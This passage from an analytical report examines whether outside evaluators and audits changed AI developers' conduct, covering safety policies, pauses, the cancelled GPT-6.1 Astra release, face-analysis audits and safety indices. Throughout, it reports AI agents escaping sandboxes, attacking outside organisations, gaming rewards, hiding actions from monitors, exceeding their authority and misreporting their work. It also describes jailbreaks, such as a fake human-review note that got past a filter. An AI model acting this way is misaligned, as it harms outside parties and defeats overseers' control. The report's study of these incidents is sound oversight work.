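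| Who decides after a disagreement | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, though Transluce can appeal to a board committee | Google |

The entry on Google's policy comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison that found the same vague intention in all three companies' policies. Anthropic's policy has since become the most specific. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them, which leaves the decision with OpenAI.

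Anthropic requires outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and the model it covers is "highly capable". A model is "highly capable" only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research. A heavily redacted report on a weaker model needs no outside review, though METR has reviewed several such reports at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

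The European code adds its own requirement for signatories. The American state acts hold a company to its published framework, but the company can choose which document counts as that framework. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Gallagher says that Anthropic published a separate and much thinner framework to satisfy California's law. The detailed policy, which contains the promises about external review, stayed voluntary.

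OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under Californian and European law, while its Preparedness Framework still contains the practices that OpenAI (2026) says go beyond those duties. An attorney general who wanted to enforce a promise about outside evaluators would first have to establish which document contains it.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

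Anthropic's original 2023 policy gave some findings an automatic consequence. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

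Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, removed this commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't. In exchange, it added the regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap.

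Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

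Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason that is more relevant to outside findings. Gallagher quotes him saying the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. But the pressure is still a problem, because the more a finding would hurt the company, the more reason its staff have to explain it away. A softer rule reduces that pressure but lets the company accept the finding and carry on.

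Karnofsky concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pause even if others didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the LessWrong version was more critical, recalling that employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment and had told the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. Zvi's summary of the change, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else has already released one.

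Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations:

- It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

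Neither applies in a close race with even one careless competitor, the case that originally worried people most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too. So an evaluator who found a serious danger during such a race could persuade Anthropic to stop, but couldn't point to a rule that required it.

### When the evaluator and the company disagree

In November 2026, whether Anthropic's models had met the company's threshold for automated research became a serious question. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling is a demanding standard because it means two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year would multiply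 it by 9 × 9, or 81.

Anthropic had revised this definition in April and again in July, when it said that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they merely prevented a trend from slowing. It published both changes with its reasons, and it is probably right that the idea is hard to define. But a company that can redefine a threshold while approaching it has a lot of control over when the threshold is met.

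On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's wider assessment found progress to be roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, based on the report and the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

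Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy (his post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Four days after METR's report, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on its current models.

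External review is compulsory only if a particular model crosses the threshold, so Anthropic and METR could agree that the company has reached the threshold without triggering the requirement. Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead is broader because it includes a model that Anthropic will "imminently develop". But it also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and Anthropic judges that evidence itself.

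Gallagher describes two earlier disputes in which the company's reading of its own rule also prevailed:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model rated High in cybersecurity. Critics said that this rating required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure.
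- Google has promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". That month it released an update of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that it had done additional ones.

No independent body could rule on either dispute before the release. Dario Amodei now wants a law to change this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes compulsory risk assessment, testing and auditing. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the law would let regulators block releases, and even training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Licensed private organisations could do some of the testing, but only the regulator could block a release or training.

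### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases as a condition for continuing large training runs. A safety case is an organised argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about both developing and releasing a model, and counts training as part of development.

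In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI had already promised adequate safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, even if nobody plans to release it. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). A safety case would add a written argument that someone could check before the training run continued.

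For a training run in which agents practise hacking, the main claim might be that the agents will harm nobody outside the company. To support it, staff could argue that the agents can't reach the internet, and that if they did, a monitor would detect it and someone would stop the run in time. Staff would need evidence for each part of the argument, such as the results of a drill in which someone planted an escape attempt.

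The alert of 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face attack, would have refuted the claim about isolation. A strict rule would have required staff to stop the run until they had fixed the argument, so the on-call staff would have had to justify continuing the run rather than stopping it.

This would also change the effect of a critical review. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusions despite weak arguments, but if a run may continue only when a written case justifies it, a weak argument should delay the run even if its conclusion is true. Companies will find this irritating, and some of the delays will achieve nothing.

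Much still depends on who judges a safety case. If OpenAI's own leaders do, it may become just a longer risk report. Anthropic also now asks for strong arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards, but admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Transluce will at least see some safety case documentation during its pilot at OpenAI, though OpenAI has not asked it to approve any safety cases.

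### What a board committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings from this pilot. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, it said the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. This gives the committee more power than any evaluator and makes it the only recipient outside management that could delay a release over a finding.

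Transluce's published terms set no deadline for a reply from the committee that receives its findings, and don't require the committee to explain a decision to do nothing. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its monitors, the committee could order a repair, accept management's assurance that one was under way, or simply note the report, and the public couldn't tell which. The committee could fix much of this by publishing how many serious findings it had received and how many remained open, without describing any of them.

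Directors need help from people who don't report to the executives the board oversees. A director who receives a technical report from Transluce and a rebuttal from OpenAI's staff may otherwise defer to the staff, who know the systems better. A short private meeting with the evaluators would help, as would a budget for a second opinion.

At Anthropic, the Trust can demand an external review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewer. These powers are useful because management can't choose a friendly reviewer on its own. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to wait for a review the Trust has requested before going ahead with a release.

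### Keeping track of repairs

Findings about particular weaknesses often go straight to engineers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company used the government testers' feedback to improve its protections. A register of findings lets someone check later whether a fix worked.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a similar public record, although it tracks goals rather than findings. In February 2026, the company set itself a goal for 1 January 2027 of finding ways around its safeguards at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It specified the comparison that would show success, recorded the goal as complete on 6 October and removed it from the list on 19 October. This is better than most public promises because readers can see the original wording and the test. But Anthropic itself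 ran the comparison and decided that it had succeeded.

The table shows how two registers might have recorded OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken control of the package service. The entries are invented, but the repair and closure date in the middle column match what OpenAI did.

| Field | Entry that closes too early | Entry that covers the whole fault |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A software flaw gave agents control of the package service | Agents with impossible tasks look for a way out, and the network let them through |
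| Severity | High, because they compromised an internal service | Critical, because they could reach other organisations |
| Owner | The engineer who maintains the service | The executive who can stop the tests |
| Deadline | 7 July | 19 July, with the tests off until closure |
| Repair | Patch the flaw | Patch the flaw, remove impossible tasks and block outside connections |
| Independent retest | None; the engineer confirms that the old method fails | Outside testers run new agents on blocked tasks in a sealed copy of the network |
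| Closure | The owner closes it on 7 July | Someone other than the owner closes it after reading the test logs |

Every statement in the middle column could be true. The engineer patched the flaw on time and the old method no longer worked, but agents reached the internet again on 8 July through a different flaw. The entry covered the first flaw but not why the agents were looking for one.

The retest also has to be large enough. Even after 300 clean runs, the escape rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 12 escapes among 1,200 agents, roughly the number involved in July. To bring that below one escape, the testers would need either roughly 3,600 clean runs or a second barrier that works even when the first fails.

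A company can also close an entry by changing the requirement. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that it had completed evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It resolved the issue by extending the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension may well have been a good decision, and Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself. But unless the register also recorded that the deadline had moved, the entry would look the same as one closed by testing on time.

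## Checking whether AI developers changed their conduct

When a company fixes a problem that an outside evaluator reported, the evaluator deserves credit only if the company would not have fixed it anyway. To check this, a reader needs the dates of the finding and the change, because a change that began before the finding can't be a response to it. The reader also needs a stated or documented link between the two, and has to weigh other explanations for the change, such as an accident, a lawsuit, bad publicity or an existing company plan.

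Anthropic's looser terms for evaluators show why exact dates matter when judging whether publicity changed a developer's conduct. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported the terms on 15 October 2026, days after Reuters revealed that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted control over what evaluators published. The shift may have begun before the Reuters story appeared, even though the timing suggests that the publicity caused it. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations. Reporters' questions may still have had some effect before publication.

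A company's explanation of why it changed its conduct is evidence, though the company may prefer to credit an evaluator rather than an accident. The explanation is more convincing when the company identifies a specific flaw and the specific change that fixed it.

### Flaws that government testers found in 2025

In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, tried to break into ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws but at first thought they were useless to attackers because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.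 OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

The attribution here is unusually clear because the flaw was specific and the gap of only one day makes a lawsuit or an earlier plan an unlikely explanation for the change. OpenAI might have found the flaw itself later, but it had already released the product without finding it.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI was broader, so it is harder to attribute specific changes to it. From May 2025, UK AISI staff looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards for many harmful requests. OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. The staff filed more than a dozen reports. OpenAI says some reports led it to change the product, some to change enforcement, and some to retrain its filters, but it doesn't say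 how many led to no change.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI believes the safeguards became substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. But neither organisation gives a success rate for the same attacks before and after the repairs. OpenAI also ran more than 5,000 hours of other tests on these safeguards, and those tests probably account for part of the improvement.

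Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect its Claude models. The testers found that they could get past a filter by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material, and Anthropic patched this. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic says that finding led it to restructure its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack, which is a bigger change than a patch.

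Official statements are weaker confirmation of the companies' repairs than they seem. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits CAISI's research for "concrete security improvements", but refers readers to the companies' posts for the details. The UK AI Security Institute does the same. Both agencies and both companies benefit from appearing to have cooperated successfully. Still, the government testers knew what they had found and could have objected if the companies had invented the repairs.

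None of these repairs required a company to give up a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August while the work with UK AISI continued.

### Changes after METR's reviews

METR wrote that its first review of an Anthropic risk report led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The changes to the report were useful if the earlier draft would have misled readers, but they don't establish that Anthropic trained, tested or released a model differently.

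METR's review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6 came too late to affect the original release. METR published it on 12 March 2026, weeks after customers began using the model. Because of the delay, METR could draw partly on its own measurements of the released model, which gave it better evidence.

Some of METR's advice matches what Anthropic did later. In March METR recommended monitoring much more of Anthropic's use of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use by the end of August. But Anthropic presents this as part of its response to the break-ins it disclosed in July, and the change went beyond the coding tool METR had written about. METR may have made the idea easier to adopt, but the break-ins are the better-documented cause.

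A similar coincidence occurred in the spring. METR's *Updates* lists a 26 March post about a staff member who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort. It attributes the effort to its new Mythos model, which well-resourced attackers might want to steal, and to growth in its infrastructure and internal use of agents. It doesn't mention METR. An effort of this size probably took longer to plan than the week or two between the post and its start, so the timing is only weak evidence that METR's work prompted it.

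One effect came from preparing for a review. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while gathering transcripts for METR, before the reviewers had found anything.

The link is also explicit in METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, says OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. Neither had verified the patches. This case meets the test for a reported change, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it worked.

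METR's list also includes a summary of its advice on gpt-oss, a pair of models whose parameters OpenAI published in 2025. This summary is a better format for such evidence because it covers both METR's recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. If every review came with one, readers could count the recommendations a company accepted or refused instead of inferring them from later announcements.

### OpenAI's pauses

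A company gives up more by pausing work than by revising a report, so a pause is stronger evidence that it has changed its conduct. The causes of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are well documented, but the company attributes them to accidents and its own tests rather than to third-party evaluations.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company suspended access to a model trained for long tasks after staff trying it out saw kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI used the failures to design new tests.

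The larger pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, citing the attack and early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold after that.

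OpenAI isolated its research systems better and began monitoring more of its training and testing. It estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If that figure is accurate, the change requires extra computing power for as long as the monitoring continues, which a purely cosmetic change would not.

Outside evaluators deserve little of the credit. METR and Redwood published their investigation of the attack on 26 August, eight days after OpenAI announced the pause. They had been working with the company for some weeks and could have influenced it privately, but OpenAI doesn't list them among its reasons for pausing. OpenAI's safety framework deserves more credit, because it already required safeguards while a model at the Critical level was being developed. On 7 August, when OpenAI decided that Astra might be at that level, it extended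 monitoring to all use of the model with tools.

Politics and money are possible explanations too. A bill introduced in Congress in July, after the attack, would require companies to be able to shut down or suspend their models, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to do so has reason to look careful but also to release its best model quickly, so it is unclear whether the planned sales made the companies more or less cautious.

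Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the release of Astra was delayed, because there is no original release date to compare with the actual one. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the release date had been unclear even before the delay. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

The next pause began about seventeen days later. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed 11 days later, on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously unknown software flaws.

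OpenAI had spent part of August strengthening these defences, but the work left routes that agents could still use. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Anyone who had judged the August pause a success would have had to reconsider within weeks.

The September escape probably explains when OpenAI began its second pause, but the company was also under other pressure. In the same period, it told The New York Times that its agents had targeted websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The publicity may have made a longer or broader pause easier to accept. Outsiders cannot easily separate the effects of the escape from those of the publicity.

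### Anthropic's halted tests and reassigned engineers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after it found that Claude had broken into real organisations. It also briefly paused its internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August, and new rules require outside partners to verify that a sandbox is sealed and to monitor each run live. Anthropic also suspended some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and some of that work was still on hold at the end of August.

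Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the search that uncovered the break-ins. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer's incident report changed what another did. It also suggests that a report can be useful even if the company that publishes it changes nothing.

Anthropic's reassignment of 150 product engineers to security began in early April, according to its post of 31 August, so the July disclosures can't have caused it. Fortune (2026) also gives April as the start. By early summer, most teams had already met the conditions for returning to their usual work. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* nevertheless describes the reassignment as news from the August post, alongside changes made after the incidents.

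Anthropic had made other expensive changes before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic described these changes on 31 August, when it had good reason to look careful. If the account is accurate, companies sometimes slow down because of their own findings, without pressure from outsiders or a public scandal. An evaluator's report therefore did not necessarily cause every safety measure that followed it.

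Anthropic also tested whether cleaner training environments make a model safer. It trained one model on 80 environments chosen because models could cheat in them. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. This comparison is useful because it tests the practice itself, but it exaggerates the benefit. All of the test model's environments were flawed, compared with perhaps a tenth of those in normal use.

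### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and describing its work to users. The model was less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it could also carry on without asking permission and use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

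Critics of voluntary safety policies would least have expected this case, because OpenAI gave up a release over its own test results. OpenAI cited only internal testing in its published explanation, though outsiders may also have tested the model.

OpenAI also faced other strong pressures at the time. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the decision came after a series of disclosed break-ins and that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. The decision fell during the September pause, which is unlikely to have helped an October launch. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product.

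OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, so it gave up one version and some time but kept most of its investment. This helps explain the decision but doesn't mean it was insincere.

The table applies the test to each change. "Credit" refers to outside evaluators only.

| Change | What came before it | Stated or documented link | Main rival explanations | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
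| OpenAI and Anthropic repair safeguards, 2025 | Flaws found by CAISI and UK AISI | Yes, for particular flaws | The companies' own tests | Strong |
| Anthropic revises its first sabotage report, 2025 | Comments from METR | Yes, in METR's review | Few | Strong, but only for the document |
| Anthropic extends internal monitoring, 2026 | METR's advice in March; break-ins found in July | Anthropic cites the break-ins | Growing use of agents | Possible |
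| OpenAI patches its monitoring, 2026 | Flaws found by METR and Redwood | Yes, but the patches are unverified | OpenAI's own security work | Fairly strong |
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack; internal tests of Astra | Yes, to both | Pressure from Congress; the planned share sale | Little |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent's escape on 20 September | Yes, to the escape | Publicity about government websites | None shown |
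| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations | Its own search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Yes | UK AISI's incident | Little for evaluators, more for incident reporting |
| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers | New model capabilities and wider use of agents | Yes, but the move predates the July incidents | An outside review published in March | None shown |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Yes, to those tests | Earlier incidents; legal pressure; product quality | None shown |

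The evidence that outside evaluators changed developers' conduct is strongest for fixes to specific flaws. The stated causes of the pauses and the cancelled release, which would have cost the companies more, are accidents and internal tests.

### An older study with a comparison group

None of these cases includes a comparison with a company that had no outside finding to respond to. An earlier study of face analysis software shows how much such a comparison adds.

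In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that classify faces as male or female. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

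| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies had all released new versions, and their error rates for this group had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, did worse than any of the three. If the whole industry had been improving at the same pace, they should have improved too.

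Nobody tested Amazon and Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so they might have started much further behind and improved just as fast. The difference between IBM and Kairos is also fairly small, so much of the contrast between the two groups comes from Microsoft and Face++. Five companies are too few to settle the question, and the researchers did not assign them to the groups at random. Even so, the evidence that an outside audit changed products is stronger here than for any frontier developer, because the same outsiders ran the same test before and after.

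Later work made the success look narrower. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji, Gebru and colleagues warned that companies may improve on the task and data an auditor chose while neglecting related ones. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley and colleagues tested a different task, detecting faces in degraded images. The systems they studied, which included products from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, made more errors on people who were older, had darker skin or looked masculine. The earlier repairs may still have worked, but they had not made face analysis fair in general.

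A much larger change came in June 2020, when IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to American police. The audits had given critics evidence, but the companies acted during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

### Scores based on documents

Several groups try to compare developers by scoring what they publish. The scores roughly show which promises are vague or undocumented, but they are much weaker evidence of what happens inside a company.

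Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting models' parameters against theft, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero may mean poor security, or good security that the company hasn't disclosed. The study scored the companies only once, so it can't show whether their conduct changed over time.

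*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) similarly scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could improve considerably by copying one another. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a clear threshold for pausing development. This study, too, covers only one point in time, and it grades the frameworks' content without checking whether the companies follow them.

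The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. Independent experts grade companies using public information and answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, which covered seven companies, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In the December edition, which covered eight, Anthropic stayed at C+, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind rose to a C. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might threaten human survival.

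These small rises are difficult to interpret. The indicators changed between editions, and Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) invites each company to "showcase additional information" about its practices. A company can therefore improve its grade by filling in the form more fully, which would be useful to readers but would not make its models safer.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford had tightened the indicators and changed the set of companies, which accounts for part of the fall.

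Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a point for disclosing how it acquires training data. The evidence is a passage in a system card that lists sources such as public web pages, paid contractors and users who agreed to share their data. The point is fair because the index scores whether the company disclosed its methods, but an auditor would still need to check whether the list was true and complete.

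#### The Midas Project's record of broken promises

The Midas Project tracks individual promises by AI companies and publishes apparent violations on a site called Watchtower. This assesses conduct more directly than a general score does, because it compares a written rule with what the company then did.

Gallagher's clearest example is xAI. She writes that in August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said the rule didn't apply because the model was for coding. The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but her remark that it was just below the threshold makes sense only if it is the rate of lying.) A score so close to the limit might result from luck, improvement or training aimed at that test,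 and an outsider can't tell which.

She also notes that Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the disputed Deep Think update. This suggests that users spent that week with an unannounced model while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Google may still have done further safety tests, as it said it had.

Watchtower can't be used to calculate a compliance rate, because it tracks violations and doesn't count the promises that companies kept. Violations are also easier to find when a company's promises are precise. The Midas Project wants stronger regulation, so it has a reason to emphasise failures. Its cases are most useful when read individually, because readers can compare the rule with what the company did.

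#### Better documents and safer practice

A company's score can change even when the way it develops its models does not. The score can rise because the company writes down what it already does or learns what the graders reward, and it can fall because the graders raise their standard.

A developer's conduct can also improve while its written commitments get weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety framework to remove its commitment to pause, which should have lowered its score on any rubric that rewards such commitments. A few months later, it suspended risky training environments for several weeks. xAI's precise rule, by contrast, had no apparent effect on the first release it should have stopped.

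Anthropic received some of the best grades in the 2025 safety indices, yet its models broke into outside organisations in 2026 and the company took months to notice the first case. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal any sign of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. An index would reflect this change in practice only if Anthropic described the new tests and the graders had a criterion for them.

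### No effect, and some harm

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a fairly clear case of criticism that led to no visible change. OpenAI defended its reading of its own framework, and the model stayed on the market. Cases in which a company ignored a contracted evaluator are harder to find. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of these assessments. If a company ignores a finding that the evaluator isn't allowed to publish, the case stays out of the public record, so the published cases probably make outside evaluation look more effective than it is.

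A finding can reach the right people and still have no effect. Anthropic discovered that some of its staff had dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept the faulty environments in use longer. Staff could dismiss outside evaluators' warnings in the same way, especially if they already receive more warnings than they can check.

Outside evaluation has become more common, but the time allowed for testing has shrunk in some cases. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for assessments that had once taken months. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient. Automation could well justify part of the reduction, but it doesn't help much with dangers that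 people discover only after weeks of experimenting with a model.

Assessments can also serve as publicity. According to CNA, AI companies present external evaluators as a way to develop the technology safely without slowing down. If regulators accept that argument, a company could avoid a stricter rule by using a narrow review that has no power over releases. The company would benefit as soon as it announced the review, months before anyone knew the findings.

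Some evaluations have directly caused harm. Tests by Irregular and UK AISI let models attack organisations that had never agreed to take part. Evaluators are also attractive targets for attackers because they hold confidential information from several developers. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes that they reached nothing sensitive, but a breach at an evaluator with employee-level access to several companies could expose much more.

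The face analysis audits put companies under pressure to make their products work for more people, and as a side effect, companies wanted more varied photographs. In January 2019 IBM released about a million pictures from Flickr, meant to make face analysis fairer. Two months later NBC News reported that people in the pictures had not been asked for permission. The auditors had not recommended this, but a company can respond to fair criticism in a way that harms the people the audit was meant to help.

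## What audits and incident reporting achieved in other industries

Five face analysis companies were too few to establish whether an outside audit changes products. Pollution regulators and workplace inspectors oversee thousands of sites, so researchers can randomly choose some to treat differently and compare the results. The strongest experiment on private auditors took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

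### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required many of its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked strict because no auditor could serve a plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could decertify any auditor who filed a false report.

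*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these audit rules achieved little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system with four parts and left the other 240 under the old one:

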